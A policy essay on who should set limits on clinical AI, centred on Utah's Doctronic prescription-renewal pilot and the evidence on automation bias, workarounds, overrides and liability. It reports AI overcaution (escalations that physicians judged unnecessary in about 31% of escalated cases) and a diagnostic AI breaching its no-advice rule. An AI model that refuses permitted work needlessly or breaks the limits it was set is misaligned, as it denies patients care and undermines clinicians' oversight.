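Illinois passed one of the strictest state laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids AI systems to communicate with clients in therapy. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, calls it one of the first laws to explicitly ban AI from therapeutic decisions. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork, and they may use AI-drafted treatment plans that they have reviewed and approved. Nevada passed a law the same year that forbids companies to offer an AI system as a provider of professional mental health care. Utah's more permissive law allows a company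 to offer a mental-health chatbot if it discloses that the chatbot is AI and limits its use of personal information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the law as giving companies a defined path to market.

The three states regulated similar products in the same year, with much the same evidence. Their laws probably differ because their lawmakers had different views about which risks are acceptable, and elected bodies exist to settle that kind of question.

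Other proposals would either tighten or loosen the limits. A New York bill debated in 2026 would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that only a licensed professional may give. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved it. The news agency AP reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services. Many of their bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose founder also co-founded the AI software company Palantir.

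A statute is well suited to reserving therapy for humans. But legislatures tend to leave details such as a list of 192 drugs to others, because they would have to amend the statute whenever the evidence on one of the drugs changed.

### Regulators and licensing boards

The FDA regulates products, including software whose maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, and in January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on that exemption. The agency now chooses not to enforce its device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the exemption's other criteria. The previous guidance treated a single recommendation as a reason to regulate.

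The FDA also approves drug labels, such as the one that rules out metformin for patients with very poor kidney function. Doctors may legally depart from a label, so a developer who copies one into an AI as a fixed rule is choosing to make it an absolute limit on the AI.

Licensing boards can discipline doctors, but an AI has no licence, so a board usually has to act through the doctors who work with it or through the law against practising medicine without a licence. Boards also differ in legal power. Utah's medical board, for example, only advises the state.

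In India, by contrast, the medical regulator set the limit itself. Its 2020 telemedicine guidelines let AI assist a doctor but forbid AI platforms from counseling patients or prescribing to them. China's health authorities adopted a similar rule for online care in 2022. It requires the treating doctor to write each prescription and forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Both countries' rules apply to every drug, including acne cream, so neither country would allow a pilot like Nolla's.

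### Hospitals, safety bodies and developers

A hospital's authority is mostly practical, because it buys the software, decides how to set it up and is liable for negligent care. It can be stricter than the law, for example by removing daily methotrexate from the ordering menu, but it cannot permit what the law forbids. In October 2026 two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, signed agreements with Utah to test AI tools and report their findings, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

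Safety bodies such as ISMP, which publishes the advice on methotrexate, cannot force anyone to follow their recommendations. Their influence comes from their record of investigating errors. A hospital that ignored well-known advice might also struggle to defend itself after a patient died.

One way AI developers set limits is through usage policies, which are contracts with customers. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its models to give tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Anthropic's policy has required businesses that offer such advice to consumers to have a qualified professional review it first. The developer can close the account of a customer who breaks its policy, but the policy itself does not stop the model from answering.

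Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. None of them concerns ordinary medical advice, which Anthropic leaves mainly to the model's judgement. Developers can enforce a rule for millions of users, but can also change it without asking anyone outside the company.

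### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it power to set aside state rules temporarily for companies testing AI. The head of the agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign each agreement. In health care, that is usually the director of the Division of Professional Licensing. The Doctronic agreement was signed on October 23 and 24, 2025.

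Under the agreement, the division promises not to enforce certain laws while the pilot runs, including the one against unlicensed practice and parts of the state's telehealth law. It also promises not to discipline a doctor for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the doctor does not deal directly with the patient. The agreement does not give the AI a licence, and patients keep their right to sue.

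The original list had 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The patient proves their identity, photographs the label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If the answers raise no concern, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the database shows a newer prescription at a different dose, the case goes to a clinician.

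Under the signed agreement, a doctor would check renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they reached one. From then on, doctors would check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the first step to require 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs. Under the original wording, reviewing 250 patients who mostly took blood-pressure pills could have ended advance review for blood thinners too.

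### The medical board's objection

The pilot began in December 2025 and became public on January 6, 2026, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, told AP that he and his colleagues learned of it from the news.

At the board's March meeting, several members told Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, that the company was in effect practising medicine without a licence, because it renewed prescriptions without seeing the patient. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that Smith feared nothing would change "until we have some deaths". Boyd said that individual doctors could not opt out of having their prescriptions renewed this way, since the choice belonged to the patient.

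On April 20, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members (eight doctors and three physician assistants) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately pending further discussion. The board (2026) argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because someone has to check whether the dose still suits the patient, whether new side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that check may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board supported the legislature's wish to explore AI and offered to help the office do so safely, but it wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before launch.

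Smith, speaking for himself, gave AP the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. When he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical situation has changed.

The letter dates the agreement to January 6, but the parties signed it in October. The state could therefore have told the board during the several weeks between signing and launch.

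### The state's reply

Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of the licensing division, answered the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they wrote that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a licensed physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The AI could not start a drug or change a treatment plan. Several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggested changes. If the pilot missed its safety benchmarks, the office could modify or cancel it.

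They also reminded the members that the board is advisory and added in a footnote that it should make such recommendations in public meetings. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could review them.

The state had the better argument on immediate danger. As long as a doctor approves every renewal, the AI's mistakes should reach few patients, and the board's letter did not identify anyone the pilot had harmed. But that argument applies only to the first phase, which the pilot was meant to move beyond. The state also relied on its medical reviewers without publishing their overall conclusions, and KUER's questions about them went unanswered at the time.

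The state also had a sound legal basis. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) requires the office to consult "relevant agencies" about an agreement's terms but only allows it to consult outside experts about an applicant, and it never mentions the medical board. The licensing division was the relevant agency, and its director signed the agreement. Still, the board exists to advise that division, and an advisory board seems to serve little purpose if it learns of a decision like this one from the news. The office now calls the licensing boards' role "substantial" and cites the duty to consult.

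### The memorandum on health records

One complaint about the pilot was that Doctronic's AI could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, addressed this complaint. A Surescripts record lists the prescriptions a patient has filled, but a full health record may also include recent blood tests, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy, or a note that a specialist stopped the drug last month.

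The office considered three options. It could forbid renewals unless Doctronic obtained the record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. It could require Doctronic to recommend one of these and note the reason if the patient declined. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged. It chose the second, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and an absolute requirement might exclude many of them.

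Its main argument was that ordinary care often falls short of the same standard. Covering doctors approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The memorandum sets out two limits of this comparison: a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and a full record matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

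The office also argued, less convincingly, that a full record would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the original list includes levothyroxine, for which doctors regularly test thyroid function, and metformin, whose safe use depends on kidney function. The memorandum itself names thyroid and kidney tests among the useful things in a full record.

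The office also proposed new limits on particular drugs, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns in public:

- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, should come off the list, along with any others of its kind.
- Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI should ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and any "yes" should send the case to a doctor. These patients should also see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.
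- The AI should never renew a short, tapering course of steroids by itself.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a doctor at 90 days.

The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from Doctronic's list. The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but its members' objections helped produce some of the pilot's most specific limits.

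### What the results show

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that about three months after launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. It also says that outside testers had found weaknesses a determined user might exploit, and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew and escalated the case, physicians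 thought the decision was right 69% of the time and overly cautious the rest.

For every 1,000 requests, that means:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved the renewal | 22 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician found it too cautious | 87 |

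The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the office has started an independent review.

A deeper problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the physician would not know about them either, and the two could agree on a dangerous renewal. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that an AI is safe to use without them. It urged the board to oppose unsupervised renewals until independent evidence supported them.

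Utah welcomed the AI's caution and wrote in the data sheet that it was not "rushing" to reduce that caution, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Utah's later agreements have clearer conditions. Legion Health's AI can renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Nolla's acne pilot goes further than either renewal scheme, because its AI starts new treatment.

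| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs | Treat milder acne with eight topical drugs |
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review everything afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
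| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with doctors required | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set Legion's thresholds. If it applied them to Doctronic, neither the 91% nor the 97% would be high enough for Doctronic to leave the first phase. The figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a patient could reasonably ask why Legion's narrower pilot has to meet a stricter test.

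The state also changed how it treats the board. Nolla met with the board before approval, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews, according to HealthDay. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office, and new proposals will also go to outside evaluators. KPCW reports that Boyd wants to involve more stakeholders and expertise.

Nolla's limits may change. Its chief medical adviser told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and that the company is exploring birth control. TechTarget reports that the health-law scholar Michelle Mello uses the term "scope creep" for the risk that, once people have accepted an AI system, its maker can change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. The office's director can also amend Doctronic's protocol without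 the board's consent, and could use that power to loosen a safeguard as easily as to tighten one.

### Whether federal law still applies

A state can promise not to enforce its own laws, but it cannot waive federal ones. The Doctronic agreement acknowledges this and makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

The legal scholars Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, with the physician Ravi Parikh, argue that federal law may still apply in two ways, the first of which is device law. Doctronic's AI deals with patients and can decide on a treatment, so the exemption for software that advises clinicians does not fit it well. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah who has a medical degree, told KUER that the AI meets the federal definition of a medical device.

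The second is drug law, which requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. Utah's pilots put a licensed physician's name on every prescription. It is unclear whether that satisfies the law when the physician never looks at the case, and the sponsors of the Healthy Technology Act evidently thought the law needed changing before an AI could prescribe.

Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. They would not tell AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission. When the pilot launched, the FDA declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview, Becker's Hospital Review reported. An FDA spokesperson later told AP that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Boyd has focused on the state's role and left the FDA to determine its own.

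As a result, the state has waived some of its rules and the FDA has not intervened. Aaron objects that neither state nor federal checks are protecting patients. The state can reply that it replaced the waived rules with its own conditions, some stricter than those on an ordinary telehealth company. But those conditions depend on a contract that lasts a year at a time, and the FDA could later decide that the pilots needed its approval all along. Hooper Lundy thinks similar disputes may arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also let companies test AI under relaxed rules.

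### Comparing the claims to authority

The medical board's best claim to authority is its expertise. Its members know how a patient on a blood thinner can deteriorate between appointments, and the May memorandum shows that such knowledge improves the limits. But other clinicians have this expertise too. The office consulted some of them, and its advisory group includes doctors, pharmacists and Mello, one of the pilot's critics, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board. AP reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program was a doctor, so the clinicians had only an advisory role.

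Expertise also does not settle which standard to use. The board compared the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal. The office compared it with common practice, which may be a quick approval from a queue. A pilot could be worse than the first and better than the second. Choosing between these standards means deciding how much risk to accept in return for easier access, and doctors have no special authority over that choice.

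The office has the stronger democratic mandate. Elected legislators created it, told it to run these pilots and required it to report to them every year. But they let two appointed officials decide together on specific questions, such as whether an AI should renew blood thinners, rather than voting on them. The pilot also suspends part of the state's older laws restricting prescribing to licensed people. The mandate is therefore a good basis for a temporary experiment but a much weaker one for permanent change.

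Doctronic knows its system best because it can see every conversation and near miss, while the state mostly sees monthly reports. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that the state was mostly accepting the company's word and should have demanded data on renewals before launch. The company's knowledge is a reason to make it disclose more, but a poor reason to let it set its own limits, because it earns money from renewals and hopes to expand.

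A company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, but Doctronic's terms of service said that it could not be liable for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It now forbids companies in its program to disclaim liability broadly and requires them to carry insurance or insure themselves.

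The office tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", but in the Doctronic agreement the licensing division promises not to enforce rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber. An injured patient can still sue, but the doctor may face no professional discipline. Doctronic must also cover the office and the division against claims arising from its work, so neither the office nor the board would normally have to pay if a limit turned out to be wrong.

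Everyone in the dispute has competing interests. A health policy director at the Cicero Institute attributes resistance to medical AI mainly to doctors' economic fears, and doctors do stand to lose work if AI takes over renewals. The institute also has ties to the AI industry. The office has no financial stake in Doctronic, as it stressed in its letter to the board, but the legislature told it to encourage the responsible deployment of AI, and a failed pilot would embarrass the office. The board's warning about "financial motivations" was fair as applied to the company, but the board offered no evidence against the state in its letter.

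Motives are a reason to check an argument more carefully, but they do not refute it. The concern about flecainide was sound no matter who raised it, and so was the office's point that many ordinary renewals get little review.

Giving the board a veto would go too far. Its members could block a competitor to their own profession, and without any pilots nobody would learn how the AI performs. Leaving the board to find out from the news was unnecessary and harmful, because it delayed advice that the state later used. A better rule would require the office to show the board each proposal before launch, and before any step that reduces doctors' review, and to publish a written answer to the board's objections. Tightening a limit could remain quick. The procedure for Nolla comes close to this, although the board's role there depends largely on the office's goodwill.

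For the longer term, the office has asked the board to help it assess four ways of regulating clinical AI. Under one, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor the AI through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. Bressman also favours a licensing system for AI with common standards of readiness. Under either plan, someone would still have to decide which drugs a newly licensed AI may not prescribe.

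## Limits on the AI and the clinician's judgement

Some limits restrict only what the AI may say, while others restrict what the clinician may order. If a hospital forbids its AI to recommend daily methotrexate, an oncologist can still order it in the usual way. If the hospital also removes "daily" from the ordering menu, the oncologist has to go through the pharmacy. When a doctor complains that rules are replacing medical judgement and a developer replies that doctors remain free to decide, they may be talking about different kinds of limits.

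Clinicians draw conclusions from what software leaves out as well as what it shows, so a limit on what the AI may say could harm their judgement even though it only removes a suggestion.

### What clinicians infer from silence

Hospital laboratories have tried something similar for years. When a laboratory grows bacteria from a patient's sample, it tests which antibiotics work against them. Many laboratories deliberately leave some effective drugs out of the report, such as those that kill an unnecessarily wide range of bacteria, but doctors may still prescribe the omitted drugs. *Improvements in antimicrobial reporting in Australian and New Zealand laboratories* describes this practice, called selective reporting, as widely recommended.

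Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of selective reporting of antimicrobial susceptibility testing report*, gave 53 clinicians at a Chinese hospital invented cases of urinary infection, with both full and shortened laboratory reports. The full report for a simple bladder infection listed 25 drugs, and 20 of the 45 clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic after seeing it chose a fluoroquinolone, a type of broad-spectrum drug. The short report listed six drugs, and none of the 40 clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic after seeing it chose a fluoroquinolone, although they could have asked the laboratory for the other results.

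The short report led the clinicians away from one class of drugs, but few of them chose an appropriate replacement. Most switched to cefazolin or ampicillin, which the report listed, and only four of the 53 responses were appropriate by the study's criteria, up from none.

The effect is less consistent on real wards. *Antimicrobial Stewardship Techniques for Critically Ill Patients with Pneumonia* describes an intensive care study in which the laboratory reported results for cefepime, a broad-spectrum drug, only if the bacteria resisted a narrower one. Average use of cefepime fell from 1.23 to 0.81 days per patient encounter, while deaths and readmissions did not change. But *Impact of suppressing ciprofloxacin susceptibility results on antibiotic utilization* reports that when another laboratory withheld ciprofloxacin results, use of fluoroquinolones stayed the same, although doctors used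 more of two alternatives.

These studies do not show why the omissions worked. Some doctors may have assumed that a missing drug was unsuitable, and others may just have picked from the list they saw. A clinical AI could prevent both by stating that a rule excludes isotretinoin and that it has not assessed whether the drug would suit this patient. A laboratory leaves drugs out to discourage their use, so it would not want such a notice. A hospital that limits its AI because the AI might misjudge a drug has no such reason to discourage doctors from considering that drug.

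Clinicians can also take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In three cases the software gave no warnings, and the students knew this. In three it warned correctly, and in the other three it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one.

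| Software | Dangerous prescription missed | Safe drug left out |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warnings | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong warnings | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students did much worse with faulty software than with none, even though the researchers had told them the alerts were occasionally wrong and had built a drug reference into the system. Practising doctors might do better. The faulty software also made two mistakes at once, so some students may have stopped looking for problems after seeing the false warning. Even so, a hospital that blocks a few dangerous orders should tell prescribers which dangers the software does not check. Otherwise, a doctor who knows the software stops daily methotrexate may assume it also stops methotrexate for a patient with failing kidneys.

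An AI can influence treatment without recommending anything. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought it was. A ban on recommending the drug would not have prevented this, because the AI had only supplied information.

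### An AI that may not advise the patient

Google's patient-interviewing system, AMIE, has been tested under a much broader limit. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that is not allowed to give patients any individualized medical advice. The ban covers diagnoses, treatments, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes suggested for a particular patient. After the interview, the AI writes a note for a physician with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician can edit both, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

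The model's instructions forbid it to give advice, but worried patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer. The checking agent therefore rewrites any reply that contains advice. It has at most three attempts, so that the patient doesn't wait too long.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, going through each one with the AI, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two groups of clinicians, with 20 people in each, worked under the same ban as the AI. Another 20 physicians, who had more experience, reviewed the notes without knowing whether a clinician or the AI had written them. Independent physicians then rated the results, and an automated grader checked the diagnoses.

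| Result | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individualized advice given | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Overall result rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

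The AI broke the ban in six consultations, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in five, and the physicians in 17. The AI's breaches were mild, and the raters considered none of them definite. In one borderline case, it told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would help. One physician, by contrast, told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test so that her dose could be adjusted, before the reviewer had seen the plan.

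The reviewers' edits made the AI's diagnosis worse in 13 of the 60 cases (21.7%), better in four and no different in the other 43. But reviewers also consistently corrected details the AI had invented, often advised more urgent care, and improved the follow-up plans. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

Vedadi and colleagues give several reasons for caution. A single rater decided whether each conversation contained advice, but when three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations, they agreed on only 80%. The clinicians had no training in interviewing under a ban on advice, which is especially unnatural for physicians, who learn to work towards a diagnosis as they ask questions. The reviewers had no training in their task either, and wanted more ways to contact the patient or arrange urgent care. Actors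 typing through prepared scenarios are also a poor substitute for real patients. Finally, the AI's diagnoses started out the most accurate, so edits had more room to make them worse. Google's parent company funded the study and employed its authors.

The ban was absolute as written, but language models had to decide what counted as advice, so the AI sometimes broke it. Six breaches in 60 consultations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 20%, so the sample is too small to measure how often the AI fails. A developer could make the ban easier to keep by narrowing it to diagnoses, drugs and doses, since a suggestion to write down blood pressure readings is unlikely to hurt anyone.

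The review succeeded in making a physician answerable for every plan, but as a way to improve the diagnosis, it usually made no difference and did more harm than good when it did. The reviewers also started from the AI's proposed diagnosis and a message that was ready to send. A hospital that wants an independent opinion could ask physicians to write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, although this would use up some of the time saved.

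Google's next version worked under a looser limit. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it on 100 real patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. The AI told patients about possible diagnoses, in tentative terms, for them to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if, for example, it risked harming the patient. No physician had to stop one, and they corrected any errors with the patient immediately afterwards.

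The AI's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. The team still withheld the AI's treatment plans from patients and clinicians. Blinded raters found these plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' own, but less practical and cost-effective. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better than they would have under the full ban. The clinic had excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental-health complaints. Live supervision takes far more of a physician's time than reviewing a note later, because the physician has to follow the whole conversation.

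### Working around a block

Clinicians can ignore an AI's recommendation if they disagree with it, but when the software blocks an order, they have to find another way to treat the patient, which sometimes means entering false information.

At one Dutch hospital, the record system accepted orders for blood tests only after a patient's visit had started. Physicians who wanted to order tests in advance clicked "start patient visit" before the patient arrived. This also started billing, so if the patient never came, the hospital had to make sure nobody paid for tests that were never done. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, found 11 workarounds in the hospital's internal medicine department more than two years after the hospital adopted the system. Staff also shared login details, entered incorrect data and left fields empty.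 The benefits, mainly saved time, usually went to the person using the workaround, while patients and the hospital bore many of the risks.

Many workarounds begin with a reasonable need. Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, observed 47 staff at a Dutch university hospital, made about 200 hours of recordings and identified 15 reasons for workarounds. Sometimes the system required information that neither the user nor the patient had, and sometimes the right option was missing, as when a doctor wanted to order 3.75 mg of prednisone but the menu offered only 2.5 or 5 mg. An allow-list will cause the same problem whenever its author leaves out something patients need. A later review of 62 studies by Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers (2022), *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems*, added enforced actions and distrust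 of the system as reasons. Prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* also said that inflexible ordering could force them into errors.

A workaround can help a patient, such as by getting an urgent drug to the ward sooner. But it also hides the problem from the people who could fix it, because the record they see shows an order that followed the rules. The doctor who filled in a chemotherapy template for a man with arthritis left such a record. Clinical AI makes false entries more dangerous because it may later read them as facts. If a doctor invents a cancer diagnosis to get past a block on daily methotrexate, an AI that checks the record next month will conclude that the cancer exception applies.

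These studies relied on observation and interviews, and most of the workarounds they describe did not involve limits on drugs. The studies show that workarounds are common and persistent, but not how often a blocked order leads to one or how often patients are harmed.

### Ways to contest a limit

Clinicians have less reason to deceive the software if they can challenge it openly. A hospital can let them ask a second person for approval, give a written reason, or request a change to the rule.

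A second person can recognise a true exception, such as Meehl's broken leg, and can also stop a prescriber who only thinks there is one. This works best if the second person knows something the prescriber may not, as a pharmacist often does. But approval can come to depend on rank. MeriTalk reported that Senator Ed Markey, introducing a bill on overriding clinical AI, described nurses who cannot override software without someone else's permission. A nurse at the bedside may know more about the patient than the person whose permission she needs. Approval also takes time, and patients in the warfarin trial waited too long for treatment after a hard stop.

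Writing down a reason is much quicker and leaves the decision with the clinician, so it suits limits that the hospital is willing to let clinicians break. The rule's author can also learn from the reasons, provided that busy clinicians don't type "clinically indicated" every time.

Asking for reasons only when clinicians disagree with the software makes agreement the easier choice. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment could keep a drug by giving a reason, but most still dropped a safe drug after a false warning. The Federation of State Medical Boards, an association of American medical regulators, takes a more even-handed approach in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). As JD Supra summarises the policy, a physician should always be ready to explain a decision, whether or not it follows the AI's recommendation.

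A change to the rule helps only later patients. Markey's bill, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), would give American health workers a formal role in such changes. According to Modern Action, employers would have to allow quick overrides and set up a committee on clinical AI, with non-managers as at least half its members.

A hospital can combine all three. It could require a pharmacist's approval where a mistake might kill the patient, accept a written reason elsewhere, and send a monthly count of approvals and written reasons to whoever wrote the rule. If pharmacists release nine out of ten blocked orders, the rule is probably too broad.

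From January 2027, California's Assembly Bill 1979 will require health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026). A limit on what an AI may recommend seems compatible with this requirement, because the clinician can still recommend a treatment that the AI cannot. An AI that blocked a doctor's orders would be harder to defend. The law may not cover a fixed rule in ordinary prescribing software, because it applies to systems that meet its definition of AI.

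A second California bill, AB 2575, would have gone further by letting workers who care directly for patients override an AI's output and barring hospitals from punishing them for it, even if the patient was harmed, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The association objected that clinicians would escape the consequences of bad overrides. The bill's author, Assembly member Ortega, replied that clinicians would still have to follow the standard of care, Capitol Weekly reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, but praised its goals and urged the legislature to return to the subject, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026).

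A nurse who fears punishment for overriding an AI may follow it when it is wrong, but a nurse whom the hospital can never discipline for an override has less reason to be careful. One option is a law that protects only those overrides that a competent colleague might also have made.

### Who is liable

American malpractice law uses roughly the same test, which is whether a competent physician in the same speciality might have acted as the defendant did. A chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) applies this test to AI, although no court had yet ruled directly on such a case. Doctors who give the standard treatment will usually avoid liability whatever the AI advised, while those who injure a patient with a nonstandard treatment will probably be liable even if the AI recommended it. The law therefore encourages doctors to treat AI as confirmation of what they would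 have done anyway.

Many limits keep an AI's suggestions close to standard care, so a doctor who follows a limited AI will usually be on safe legal ground. But a limit that rules out the standard treatment can put the doctor at legal risk. Suppose an AI is barred from mentioning isotretinoin, and a dermatologist who relies on the AI never offers the drug to a patient with severe, scarring acne. A court would ask what competent dermatologists do for such patients, and it would be a weak defence that the AI didn't mention the drug. Medical Protection, which advises doctors on legal risk, warns that the clinician is likely to remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment even when an algorithm is involved.

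Jurors may give the AI more weight than the legal test does. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to imagine judging a lawsuit over a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The physician had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose, after an AI had recommended one or the other. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision. The average ratings from 1,202 American adults were:

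| Dose the physician gave | The AI recommended it | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The patient was harmed in every version, yet the AI's agreement raised the physician's rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the physician gave. In Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, 248 physicians also rated a colleague lower for rejecting standard advice (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03).

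None of these imaginary AIs had limits on what it could recommend, but the results suggest a risk for doctors who use one that does. If a doctor prescribes a drug that the AI is not allowed to recommend, the AI's recommendation can never match the prescription. If the AI recommends a permitted drug instead, a jury may think the doctor ignored good advice. A note in the record that a rule had excluded the drug would help the doctor explain the difference.

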